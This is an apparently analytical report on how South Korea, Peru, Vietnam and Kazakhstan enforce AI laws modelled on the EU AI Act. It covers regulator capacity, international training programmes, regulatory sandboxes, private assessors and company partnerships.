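Here r is the chance that a company gets fined even though it tried to comply. Suppose the usual fine is €3 million and the authority catches a quarter of offenders. If it never fines compliant companies, the expected fine for breaking the rules is €750,000, which is more than the €600,000 the company saves by not complying. If confusion leads the authority to fine a tenth of compliant companies too, complying lowers the expected fine by only €450,000, so the company will break the rules.

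Clear guidance can therefore make a law more credible, provided regulators issue it and then impose fines. After ten months, the guidance had not settled some basic questions. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that at a Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described companies that wanted to comply but could not tell whether the law covered them.

Kang's main example was a lender that builds its own AI tool to screen loan applications. The law covers businesses that "provide" AI, and this lender could claim that it provides only loans. It would then have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and applicants who do not know this have little chance of challenging the result. Kang wanted the government to rule out this reading of the law, though she did not say that such lenders are exempt.

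This goes further than the gap Park found in the ministry's guidelines, which treat a bank that buys a scoring tool as a user whom the law protects. In that case the company that sold the tool still has duties, but if the bank builds its own, there may be nobody with duties.

Kang also asked whether "high-impact AI" includes systems that set insurance premiums or trade shares automatically, and whether it covers personnel decisions other than hiring. Cases where a person makes the final decision are also hard. If an employee looks at an AI score before refusing a loan, someone has to work out how much the score mattered. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, added that the law contains too little detail on how victims get compensation, and that it is harder to trace what went wrong when AI agents carry out many steps quickly.

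Encouragingly, Kang said that some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers even if the law did not count them as high-impact. If they adopt it, they will be doing more than the law requires at a time when nobody can fine them.

The government seems likely to clarify the law before it toughens it. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted the principle that rules for companies should clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. The committee made an exception for misuse that endangers people's lives or basic rights and that existing laws cannot handle. Clearer standards would answer many of Kang's questions but would not raise the 30 million won limit, so Min's criticism of it will still be valid when the grace period ends.

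### Peru's regulator and its means

Peru has had an AI law since 2023, but most of the detail is in a regulation the government published in September 2025. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as South Korea's law, and phases in its requirements over one to four years, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

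Peru's AI regulation prohibits some uses, sets conditions on high-risk ones, and treats the rest as acceptable. Prohibited uses include manipulation, predicting crimes from a person's profile, and mass surveillance without a legal basis. High-risk uses include hiring and school assessment. In *IA en el Perú*, León Pacheco (2025) describes the approach as following the EU's and notes that the government also looked at South Korea, China and Canada.

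Peru made a reasonable effort to be receptive by the standards of Berkowitz and colleagues. It compared foreign models, consulted the public twice and wrote its own tiers. But some of the changes weaken the law. *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), by CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, finds that the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification cover a long list of crimes, including illegal mining and money laundering, and do not require a judge's prior approval. The transparency duties also fall mainly on private companies, although the state uses AI in policing and social programmes.

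The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, is responsible for enforcement. Under Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), it supervises compliance, issues binding interpretations and monitors prohibited uses. It also runs a regulatory sandbox, trains officials, organises awareness campaigns and promotes AI start-ups. Yet the decree rules out extra treasury funding, so the bodies involved must pay for all this from their existing budgets.

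The sub-secretariat for technology and digital security is in an especially awkward position. CELE reports that the secretariat supervises partly through this unit. Under the decree, the unit also helps manage a national centre that supports public bodies in designing and training AI systems. Its staff may therefore have to judge systems that their colleagues helped build.

Under the decree, the secretariat must notify the competent authorities when it finds a breach, and they decide what to do. For a hiring tool, this might be the labour inspectorate or the data protection authority. An offender is punished only if the secretariat detects the breach and passes it on, and the other authority then acts. If the secretariat detects one breach in five and passes on half of those, and the other authority acts on half of what it receives, an offender has a 5% chance of facing any penalty. A law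 that the other authority enforces must also cover the offence. A bill from Peru's Congress would state that breaches of the AI rules are punishable under sectoral regimes, which suggests that its sponsors did not think this was already clear enough.

The rest of the state is not well prepared either. The regulation relies on data governance officers in public bodies to keep the data for AI systems accurate and representative. León Pacheco reports that only 11% of ministries had such an officer in 2025, which would be two. A draft government strategy rated the state's handling of data at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not opened an account on the national open data platform. These figures describe many of the organisations that the regulator has to supervise, though not the regulator.

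All this supports the warning about weak oversight that CEPA reported. It doesn't prove that Peru is engaging in isomorphic mimicry, since the timetable gives public bodies and companies some time to prepare, and a government that cared only about appearances would have had little need for a four-year schedule. Premature load bearing seems a more likely danger. The secretariat has more tasks than most European AI authorities and no new money. If it fails in the first few years, Peruvians may conclude that AI regulation does not work.

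### What the EU's postponement did to its imitators

When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, it showed that it will move a deadline if compliance looks too hard, so companies may now expect it to do so again. A company that sees an even chance of a second postponement will halve the fines it expects for the first year, and may put off its preparations. But if the duties had started without standards or authorities, companies would have widely ignored them, which could have done more lasting damage to the law's credibility.

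The final text handles this fairly well. The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the readiness of standards and other support, but the legislators chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can postpone the rules by delaying the standards. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

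National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the Act, since the EU also added new bans and rolled back nothing that already applied. The last claim is too strong, because the EU softened the AI literacy duty, which already applied. But the bans, the duties to inform and the rules for general-purpose models remain in place, so a country that copied those parts has lost little.

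South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan copied the EU's high-risk duties, and their laws took effect before the EU's own duties start. Under the original timetable the gap would have been five to seven months, but the postponement stretched it to almost two years. No European authority will apply the high-risk rules to a credit-scoring tool before December 2027, so officials in these countries have no European decision on one to consult. Their exporters have not yet had to prepare the European technical file, which they could have reused at home. In Vietnam, even tools that were already in use must comply by September 2027, three months before the EU's duties start.

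Domestic opponents can now also ask why a poorer country should enforce rules that the EU itself found too difficult. The objection has some merit, since even EU member states with decades of experience in regulating products were late in setting up their AI authorities. A country with fewer inspectors should expect to need more time. That is a reason to phase in the duties and hire early, but it has little bearing on whether the duties are worth having.

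Going first could even be an advantage. If the Vietnamese or South Korean authorities published well-reasoned decisions on high-risk systems in 2027, European regulators would have to take notice, and the countries that borrowed the law would have a reputation that did not depend on the EU. South Korea, however, gave up most of its head start by suspending investigations.

### Signs that an observer can check

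A journalist or investor who wants to know whether a borrowed law is serious can start by checking whether the regulator gets new money for its new duties. It will need that money, and most countries make their state budgets public. Peru's decree appears to fail this test, although the secretariat may still get more money in a later budget.

A regulator's staff numbers give a rough idea of how likely violators are to be caught. Suppose a country has 2,000 high-risk systems and one trained official can examine 40 technical files a year. Five officials would then cover 10% of the market annually, and one would cover 2%. Only staff who can read such a file should be counted, so job advertisements may be more informative than an organisation chart.

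A regulator's independence is harder to judge from a statute. The regulators in South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru all promote AI as well as supervise it, which is a warning sign but not proof. It helps to know who can dismiss the regulator's head and whether a minister can stop a case. A decision against another government body, or against a company the government has publicly championed, would be much better evidence of independence than any clause in the statute.

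A borrowed AI law is more credible if companies have the technical standards they need to comply with it. These standards specify, for example, how to test a hiring tool for bias and how much error is acceptable. Peru has assigned its national standards body to adopt suitable standards with the secretariat. The EU has only its standard on quality management so far, so a country that simply waits for EU standards will have little for its inspectors to use.

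Published decisions are the best sign that a borrowed AI law is credible, because an authority can't easily produce them without doing the work. Each should name the system, explain what was wrong with it and state what the company had to do. Decisions that clear a company also help, because other companies can learn from them what is good enough. South Korea's ministry can start publishing decisions once the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027. A ruling on a lender that built its own screening tool would be a good first case, even if the fine were small.

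## What can international capacity building supply?

Peru's digital secretariat received many AI tasks but no new money. Other governments that adopt the EU's model are also likely to run short of skilled staff. Foreign governments and international organisations offer them assessments, courses and visiting experts, but how much this helps depends on what each regulator lacks.

The regulator needs lawyers even after the law has passed. In Vietnam's law, as VGP translates it, six of the seven articles on risk tiers leave details to the government, such as the contents of a provider's notification or the form of AI labels. The regulator also needs assessors who can read the technical file of a credit-scoring tool and judge whether the bias test in it is meaningful. If they doubt a result, they need somewhere to run the tool themselves. They also need an incident register to see whether complaints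 about a tool are isolated or frequent enough to suggest a fault. When a company appeals, the judge needs to understand the dispute well enough to decide it.

### Help with drafting

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, offers countries an assessment before they start drafting rules. Its 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and its Readiness Assessment Methodology measures how well a country's institutions could put those principles into practice. Trịnh (2026), in *Đánh giá mức độ sẵn sàng về trí tuệ nhân tạo (AI)*, describes more than 180 indicators in five areas: law and institutions, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The assessment produces a report with recommendations, which the government must turn into rules by itself.

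Gabon carried out UNESCO's AI readiness assessment in 2024. In an article reposted as SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), UNESCO credits the assessment's recommendations with guiding Gabon's national strategy and prompting a technical committee on AI, but the strategy was still under development in 2026. In Kazakhstan, UNESCO launched the assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026), four months after the country's AI law took effect. The assessment can still inform amendments, which could usefully start with the definition of the law's risk tiers, since it seems to cover only harm from breakdowns.

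Other programmes help with the text of the law. The Council of Europe's *South Programme VI* offers legislative expertise on AI and data protection to countries in the Southern Mediterranean. The EU's TAIEX instrument, mainly for candidate and neighbouring countries, sends officials from member states on short missions and pays for workshops and study visits. In a few days, an experienced official can read a draft and point out, for example, that it gives a national agency a job that belongs to the EU's AI Office.

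### Vietnam, from assessment to law

Vietnam's assessment began in August 2024 with EU money. The Ministry of Science and Technology, now the country's main AI regulator, led it and consulted more than 100 participants from government, universities, companies and civil society. Trịnh, who works at the ministry, reports that Vietnam had fairly complete laws on cybersecurity, data and digital government. But its rules on AI ethics were scattered, it had no specialised mechanism to supervise them, and it lacked experts in fields such as machine learning.

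According to Truong (2025), UNESCO and the ministry launched the report on 27 October 2025. The National Assembly passed the AI law about six weeks later. The report makes 21 recommendations, each with a timetable and a priority. The table compares eight of them with the law.

| Recommendation | Timetable and priority | In the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Review and complete AI legislation | 2025–2026, high | Yes, through the law itself |
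| Set up regulatory sandboxes | 2026–2027, high | Yes; good results can reduce a company's duties |
| Teach AI ethics in schools and training | 2025–2030, high | Yes; technology ethics joins the compulsory school curriculum |
| Fund AI for languages with little data | 2025–2030, medium | Yes; the state gives priority to models for minority languages |
| Monitor AI's economic and social effects | 2025–2028, medium | Partly; indicators of AI development, and impact reports by some agencies |
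| Teach civil servants AI ethics | 2025–2030, high | Not specifically |
| Add ethical principles to public purchasing of AI | 2025–2028, medium | No; the law only favours AI products in tenders |
| Create a national AI ethics committee | 2025–2027, high | No; the science minister issues an ethics framework |

Vietnam's law follows the recommendations most closely where they suit a ministry that also promotes AI, as with sandboxes and language models. It is weakest on those that would constrain the state, such as an ethics committee or conditions on what agencies may buy. Vietnam may still adopt these, since the timetables run to 2027 or later and the government can act by decree.

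The matches don't prove that the assessment influenced the law either. IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law* reports that the government assigned the drafting to the ministry in late August 2025 and that the ministry published a draft in late September, a month before UNESCO's report. The ministry had been leading the assessment for a year by then, so its staff probably knew most of the findings. But a ministry that leads an assessment can also get its existing plans written into the recommendations.

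In Trịnh's list, none of the 21 recommendations mentions risk tiers or conformity assessment. Vietnam took those largely from the EU's Act, as Rajah & Tann Asia noted, and would probably have done so without UNESCO. It already had another study of its AI readiness, the UN Development Programme's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025), published six months earlier.

Trịnh thinks the assessment helped Vietnam most by giving it an evidence-based framework for making AI policy and showing where its policies had gaps. She adds that officials began to see AI as a public policy issue as well as a technology, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check. She worries that the assessment will remain a one-off, and suggests repeating it every three to five years. A second round would show whether Vietnam had carried out the less convenient recommendations.

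### Training assessors

The training that best fits an AI regulator's work has gone mainly to EU countries. From December 2023 to December 2025, UNESCO trained supervisory authorities with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure as its main partner. More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended in person, according to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*. The project also produced a map of the steps to comply with the AI Act, a board game called Red Flag Rising, and case studies, including one on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits.

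Regulators elsewhere can still use much of this because UNESCO has put the materials online, some in French and Spanish. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* also collects advice from an expert roundtable held under the project. A new authority in Senegal or Colombia could run the case studies at almost no cost, but it would need someone experienced enough to tell trainees where they went wrong.

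The project also helped create the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, which UNESCO launched in June 2025. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities* reports that the country has joined. UNESCO presented the network to Gabon's authorities in March 2026. The network's most practical use may be for small questions; for example, a regulator unsure how to classify a tool could ask whether another member has already examined it.

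The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the AI convention, teaches a non-binding method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The OECD describes the method's stages as preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, engagement with stakeholders, detailed assessment and planning of remedies.

Suppose a city wants software that picks welfare claims to investigate. Its officials would start by asking what the software does and which rights it could affect. They would look for features that make harm more likely, such as records that reflect past prejudice, and talk to claimants as well as caseworkers. Next they would judge how serious each harm could be and decide what to change. For instance, they might have a caseworker review every claim before an investigation starts. They would repeat these steps when the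 software or its use changed.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy* teaches this in two days. Participants work through an invented case that is too general to point to any particular country. Staff develop the case with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. About 90 people attended the first academy in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025). In 2026 the Council of Europe ran an academy on health for 30 participants and another for local authorities from 18 European countries.

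HUDERIA suits agencies that use AI, such as those in Vietnam that must write an impact report because they run high-risk systems. It is less suited to checking a vendor's technical file, because an assessor also has to know whether 200 test cases are enough to detect bias against a small minority, and that would take more than two days to teach.

The EU's Twinning programme offers longer training. An authority in a member state seconds an official to its counterpart in the partner country, usually for at least a year, and the official's colleagues make short visits. This is close to an apprenticeship, probably the best way to learn a job that depends on judgement. But no European official has enforced the high-risk duties yet. Until some have, a partner country would learn more from an experienced product safety or data protection inspector than from an AI specialist who has never handled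 a case.

Some exchanges already work this way. At ReSPA's *3rd Data Protection High-Level Exchange and Learning Week*, staff of the EU's data protection supervisor took officials through its investigation of the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 and presented its new role under the AI Act.

### Laboratories, incident registers and judges

Training courses do not provide the facilities needed to test AI systems. For hiring or credit tools, a regulator can manage with a computer, suitable test data and a good statistician. Medical AI and vehicles require much more, and a small country may do better to accept foreign test results. Vietnam's law encourages international cooperation on recognising conformity assessments, and Vietnamese inspectors can demand logs and training data from companies, which somewhat reduces the testing the state must do itself.

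An incident register needs little more than a form and a database, and a regulator could copy both from another country. Getting companies to report incidents and having staff follow up is harder. UNESCO's network could help if its members agreed on a common form. The same vendors sell in many countries, so a regulator in Libreville could learn of a fault from a report filed in Riyadh.

Training for judges and lawyers is easier to find. EuroDIG's *Legal Professionals Navigating E-learning and AI* (2026) lists courses and other help from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the EU's network for judicial training. A June 2026 conference in Cyprus launched an Arabic course on AI and human rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Advancing data protection and AI governance in the Southern Mediterranean region*. Such courses can explain how a scoring model works, but each country has to add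 training on its own statute. A Korean judge, for example, would not learn from them whether a lender that builds its own tool "provides" AI under Korean law.

### What each funder promotes

| Programme | Who pays or organises it | Dates | Reach | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO assessment of Vietnam | EU pays | August 2024 to October 2025 | One country | UNESCO's ethics recommendation |
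| UNESCO training for regulators | European Commission pays | December 2023 to December 2025 | Over 700 officials, over 15 EU states | Supervision under the AI Act |
| HUDERIA academies | Council of Europe and partners | Since June 2025 | About 90 people at the first | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| South Programme VI | EU 85%, Council of Europe 15% | November 2025 to December 2028 | Southern Mediterranean | Council of Europe conventions on data protection and AI |
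| TAIEX and Twinning | EU | Continuing | Mainly candidates and neighbours | EU law and practice |
| Chinese courses | China | Plan announced in September 2024 | Developing countries | Equal access to AI and a leading role for the UN |

The split for the Mediterranean programme comes from the Council of Europe's *The South Programme VI*. Spending on AI alone is hard to isolate. The Council of Europe's *The European Union made significant voluntary contributions in 2025* puts the Council's joint programmes with the Commission's enlargement and eastern neighbourhood department at €105.6 million, of which the EU pays €90.5 million. That total covers all subjects, so AI's share must be far smaller.

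In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had proposed. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists it among the UN's main texts on AI. The Secretary-General later reported on ways to finance such work through voluntary contributions, so how much help countries get still depends on donors. The UN University (UNU) runs a network with 124 members in 36 countries. UNU's *From Vision to Action* reports that 72% of the members come from the Global South. This membership is much more international than that of UNESCO's training for regulators.

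China's 2024 capacity-building plan promised ten courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by people at Chinese institutions, gives some idea of the outlook behind such offers. It calls for a system centred on the UN and an equal chance for all countries to develop and use AI, and it criticises other countries' export controls on technology. China has no general risk-tiered AI law, so its courses are more likely to teach separate rules on matters such as labelling synthetic content.

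Critics object that foreign advice brings the donor's model with it, and they are partly right. The Council of Europe's *Call for applications* for the local authorities' academy presents HUDERIA as help with both the EU's AI Act and the convention, and the UNESCO courses for regulators were about the Act from the start. Candidates for EU membership need this help, but countries in Africa or Asia may not. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) report concerns that EU rules fit badly where social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ from the EU's.

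Vietnam is a partial counterexample, since the EU paid for an assessment that didn't recommend risk tiers and Vietnam chose to copy them anyway. Some skills are also fairly neutral. For example, a statistician trained in The Hague can test for whatever kinds of discrimination Kenyan law forbids. The donor's influence matters more when its experts help decide which uses of AI to ban or classify as high-risk. A government could show the same draft to European and Chinese advisers and use their disagreements to identify which parts of the advice were political.

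### Does the help work?

Most public accounts of these programmes come from the organisations that run or fund them. The European Commission reports that UNESCO's project for regulators achieved its planned results, that 97% of the participants who gave feedback said it met their needs, and that all of them thought the case studies improved their understanding. These figures show that respondents liked the training. A better test would give trained and untrained officials the same technical file with ten planted errors and count how many each group found. An even better one would count how many cases the trained officials had decided after two years.

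Goitsemang (2026) and MOPAN (2025), a network of donor countries, have reviewed UNESCO as a whole from outside. Goitsemang's *Review of management and administration*, an inspection for the UN system, found that UNESCO's governing bodies had no central system for tracking decisions, which weakened accountability. This finding concerns UNESCO's governance and does not show whether a readiness assessment is worth a year of government officials' time, but it makes Trịnh's worry about follow-up more serious.

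Twinning is an older form of capacity building, which the EU's Court of Auditors reviewed in 2003. The auditors found that twinning projects had helped candidate countries prepare to apply EU law, but that it was overambitious to expect a project to produce a fully functioning, sustainable organisation. Those projects dealt with established fields such as agriculture, in countries that were about to join the EU. Building AI regulators outside the EU will probably be harder, because there is less European practice to learn from and most of the countries have no prospect of membership.

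More encouragingly, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that new EU members with stronger administrations complied better after joining. This suggests that building an administration is worth the effort, but it doesn't show how much of that strength came from foreign help.

### After the project ends

Suppose a two-year project trains ten assessors for an authority, and one in five then leaves each year. After five years, about three will remain. To keep ten, the authority needs two newly trained people every year, which a local university could supply but a short project cannot.

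Okolo and Raji describe how companies in richer countries attract AI talent with higher salaries and better resources. Their evidence concerns researchers, but regulators also compete for staff with foreign technology companies and domestic banks. An assessor who moves to a bank can still help it comply, and may know which shortcuts the authority would notice. But the authority has to replace her, and outside experts who visit for a week can't fill her post.

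Okolo and Raji therefore want the expertise to stay in the country. They propose AI policy centres at local universities, fellowships for students and officials, and mentoring between experienced and new policymakers. Regional hubs, perhaps in Nairobi, São Paulo or Jakarta, would build technical and policy expertise. They also suggest joint research funds, shared materials in several languages, and bonds to finance AI research and development. Their early examples include the Global Center on AI Governance, which opened in South Africa in 2024, and AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants.

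The university centres seem the most useful of these for a regulator, because they would keep producing graduates after the foreign experts left. Regional hubs could also solve the laboratory problem. If a testing centre costs €2 million a year, eight countries could share it for €250,000 each, provided they agreed on whose products to test first. Bonds are a poor way to pay for regulators, because a government has to repay them and an honest AI authority earns very little. Okolo and Raji don't estimate what their proposals would cost or compare them with existing aid.

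Regulators could get a share of the money governments are already trying to raise for AI. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 African states endorsed a declaration that came with a proposed $60 billion fund. Okolo and Raji describe the fund as intended for infrastructure and young companies. One-thousandth of it, $60 million, would pay 1,200 assessors $50,000 each for a year.

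## What do partnerships with companies add, and at what cost?

A regulator that is short of assessors, computers or money for training can try to get them from the companies it regulates. This may be quicker than waiting for foreign aid or a bigger budget, and the companies often know more about AI than officials do. But the companies want something in return, and granting it sometimes makes a law harder to enforce.

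Governments call many things partnerships. Four arrangements matter most for a risk-tiered law:

| Arrangement | What the state gets | What the company gets | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | An early look at new products | Advice, and lighter rules or penalties during a test | Officials learn, but have less time for inspections |
| Deal for computing power or models | Chips, data centres or AI services | Revenue and a foothold in the country | Suspending the supplier's product becomes costly for the state |
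| Company-funded training | Skilled teachers, officials or programmers | Future customers and contacts in government | Useful if it reaches inspectors, but risky if the sponsor is a company they inspect |
| Private assessors | Product checks that it doesn't have to staff | Fees for the assessor, a certificate for its client | More products get checked, by firms that live on their clients' fees |

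### How a sandbox works

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. About 50 countries had followed by 2020, according to *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have one for AI.

Suppose a start-up in an EU country has a new tool for scoring loan applicants and isn't sure the tool meets the high-risk requirements. It applies to join the national authority's regulatory sandbox, and the authority must answer within three months under Springlex's *Article 58 Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. If the authority accepts, the two sides agree on a plan to test the tool for a limited period, possibly with real borrowers.

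During the test, the authority helps the start-up find risks and explains what the law requires. It must involve the data protection authority if the tool uses personal data, and it can stop the test if there is a serious risk that nobody can reduce enough. The start-up pays no administrative fines under the AI Act as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith, but it remains liable to any borrower it harms (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu).

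At the end of the sandbox, the start-up gets a report on what it did and what the authority learned, and can ask for written proof of the activities it completed. Inspectors and outside assessors must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. The documents do not replace the conformity assessment, and going through a sandbox does not create a presumption under the Act that a product complies. For a credit-scoring tool, the company does the conformity assessment itself, so the report will probably be most useful later, when an inspector asks questions.

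### Vietnam offers more than advice

Vietnam's sandbox has three levels, and who admits a company depends on the level. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, provincial governments admit companies to the lower two levels for tests within one province, and ministries admit them for tests that cross provincial borders. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, admits companies to the third level. That level includes systems that process sensitive personal data, so a credit-scoring tool could easily fall under it.

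| | EU | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application to the competent authority and an agreed plan | An innovative product, a test plan and protection for people affected; insurance or a financial guarantee if the system could endanger lives or cause large-scale property damage |
| Rules during the test | No administrative fines for those who follow the plan and guidance | Duties lifted, reduced or adjusted within the approved test |
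| Supervision | Advice, and power to suspend the test | Monitoring, and power to suspend or end the test |
| After the test | A report that speeds up later checks | Agencies may recognise conformity results or reduce the company's duties |

The last row shows the main difference, and the legal texts support it. Under Article 21 of Vietnam's law, in VGP's translation, agencies can "consider" recognising a conformity assessment, or exempting a company from some of its duties, on the basis of test results. The EU's Article 57 has no equivalent. The EU does relax one rule inside the sandbox by letting certain public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

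MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* gives the example of a start-up that might be exempt from some documentation requirements. The exemption could be a sensible reward for a company whose product has already passed a demanding test. It could also go wrong if, for example, a lender tested its tool on 500 borrowers in one city, won an exemption from some data checks, and then used the tool on five million people across the country.

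The exemption is not automatic, however. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), relief during the test covers only the approved test, and admission is not a licence to sell. An agency must decide on any later relief, so much depends on how officials use their discretion. Provinces that compete for investment may be tempted to grant relief generously. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, raises a similar concern about EU member states, warning that companies may choose the least strict sandbox.

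Neither model has much of a record. In August 2025, according to a count cited by Marcelin, Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU, and five other countries were building theirs. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to write guidelines, published in December 2025. The guidelines may be more useful than the tests, because companies that never entered the sandbox can use them too. The EU has since given its members an extra year to set up their sandboxes.

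### What the British study measured

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. In a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and colleagues examined whether the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helped young financial technology firms raise money. The FCA accepted 118 firms in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. The researchers analysed 56 of these, after excluding large firms and those with incomplete data.

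The FCA chose firms that looked innovative, so a simple comparison of these firms with others would be misleading. The study therefore compares firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that the FCA accepted in later rounds. It also matches 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never took part but were similar in age, location, industry and a few other respects.

The two comparisons gave almost the same result. A firm's baseline chance of raising capital in any quarter was about 6%, and entering the sandbox added roughly three percentage points. The amount raised went up by about 15%, which would be $700,000 on an average deal. The effect faded after about two years.

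The size of the 15% estimate is uncertain. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the study adds one to every amount before taking logarithms to keep the zeros. The size of an estimate made this way can depend on whether the amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues found similar results with methods that handle zeros differently, so the sandbox probably helped, but the change in firms' chance of raising money is the safer figure to quote.

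Smaller and younger firms gained most, while firms whose chief executive had a background in law or financial regulation gained less. This suggests that the FCA's advice partly replaced expensive legal help. Investors also seem to have treated admission as a sign of quality, since firms raised money soon after they were admitted and more of it came from new and foreign investors.

For AI, that last finding has a downside. Investors might back a recruitment start-up because a regulator had admitted it, before anyone knew whether its tool discriminated. The regulator would look foolish if it later had to ban the product.

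The study did not test whether customers were better off or the financial system safer. A later version, summarised on the BIS page *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), adds that participating firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions, but these are also measures of business success. To find out whether an AI sandbox makes products safer, a government would have to count the faults uncovered in the sandbox before launch and the complaints afterwards, and compare these counts with those for similar products that stayed outside.

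A sandbox also occupies a new regulator's scarcest staff. The FCA gave each firm in its sandbox its own case officer. If Peru's secretariat did the same without new money, it would have to take those officers from inspections. Companies in the sandbox would then get better service, while the rest of the market would get less supervision.

### Assessors who depend on their clients

Private assessors could relieve some of this shortage. Vietnam requires outside certification for some high-risk systems, and Kenya's and Nigeria's bills would have regulators accredit auditors. Vietnam's assessment rules differ less from the EU's than MediaLaws suggests. MediaLaws describes Vietnam as bypassing the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems, but the EU also lets providers assess most uses on its high-risk list themselves.

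The assessments cannot happen without assessors, and in May 2026 VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations Vietnam had licensed to do them. A month later, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported that further guidance on how to carry out the assessments was still to come, and that the online portal where companies are supposed to notify their systems had not yet launched.

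The harder problem is that an assessor loses business if it gets a reputation for failing its clients. Suppose it checks 50 systems a year for €20,000 each. Failing a bad product may cost it that client's €20,000, while passing the product costs it nothing unless the authority finds out. But if the authority rechecks 5% of certified products and withdraws the licence of any assessor that passed a bad one, the assessor risks a year's income of €1 million. Its expected loss from passing the product is then €50,000, so it does better to fail it.

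A small authority can therefore benefit a lot from private assessors if it keeps a few capable staff to recheck their work. Without those staff, it cannot tell whether a certificate is honest or the company bought it. Vietnam's law requires assessors to be independent and technically capable, and requires agencies to monitor them periodically. It also offers small companies help with the cost of assessment, but this won't make assessors more independent if the company still chooses them.

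The European Union's 2026 amendment has a partial solution for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. The company applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The company still pays that body directly, but the body acts for the Commission, which can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. A country with only two or three assessors could copy this fairly easily by having its government assign them to companies.

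### Chips, chatbots and classrooms

South Korea and Kazakhstan made deals with AI companies while preparing to apply their tiered laws. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT to explore building data centres outside the Seoul region. Later that month Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to the country. Up to 50,000 were for a programme led by the ministry, and the rest were for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

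The Nvidia deal creates little conflict with the AI law, because the law regulates AI products and services and barely covers chips. The OpenAI deal could create more, because OpenAI's largest models may fall under South Korea's rule on very large models. The ministry that wants OpenAI's data centres would then also receive its safety reports. There is no sign that the ministry has favoured OpenAI, since a memorandum of this kind usually commits neither side to build anything and the ministry has suspended fines for everyone. Its impartiality will be easier to judge in 2027, if it starts investigating companies.

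Kazakhstan's deal was for software and skills. In late 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply the country's teachers with about 165,000 licences for ChatGPT Edu, its chatbot for education, and Freedom Holding, a financial group based in Kazakhstan, agreed to pay for them. The state gets a tool for its schools at little cost, and OpenAI gets teachers who know its product best. Freedom Holding also owns a bank, which has to follow the AI law if it uses AI to score borrowers. Nothing suggests that the group asked for favours, but an official investigating the bank would know that its owner had paid for the teachers' licences, and that could influence the investigation.

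Teaching people to use AI helps enforce an AI law only if some of them become inspectors. Vietnam's law offers incentives to companies that take part in training and lets the national AI fund accept foreign sponsorship. The fund can pay to train the AI workforce, and the law does not stop a sponsor from paying to train the officials who supervise that sponsor. A company's engineers can reasonably teach inspectors how a language model works, but someone else should teach them how to decide whether that company has broken the law.

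### Can a government regulate its supplier?

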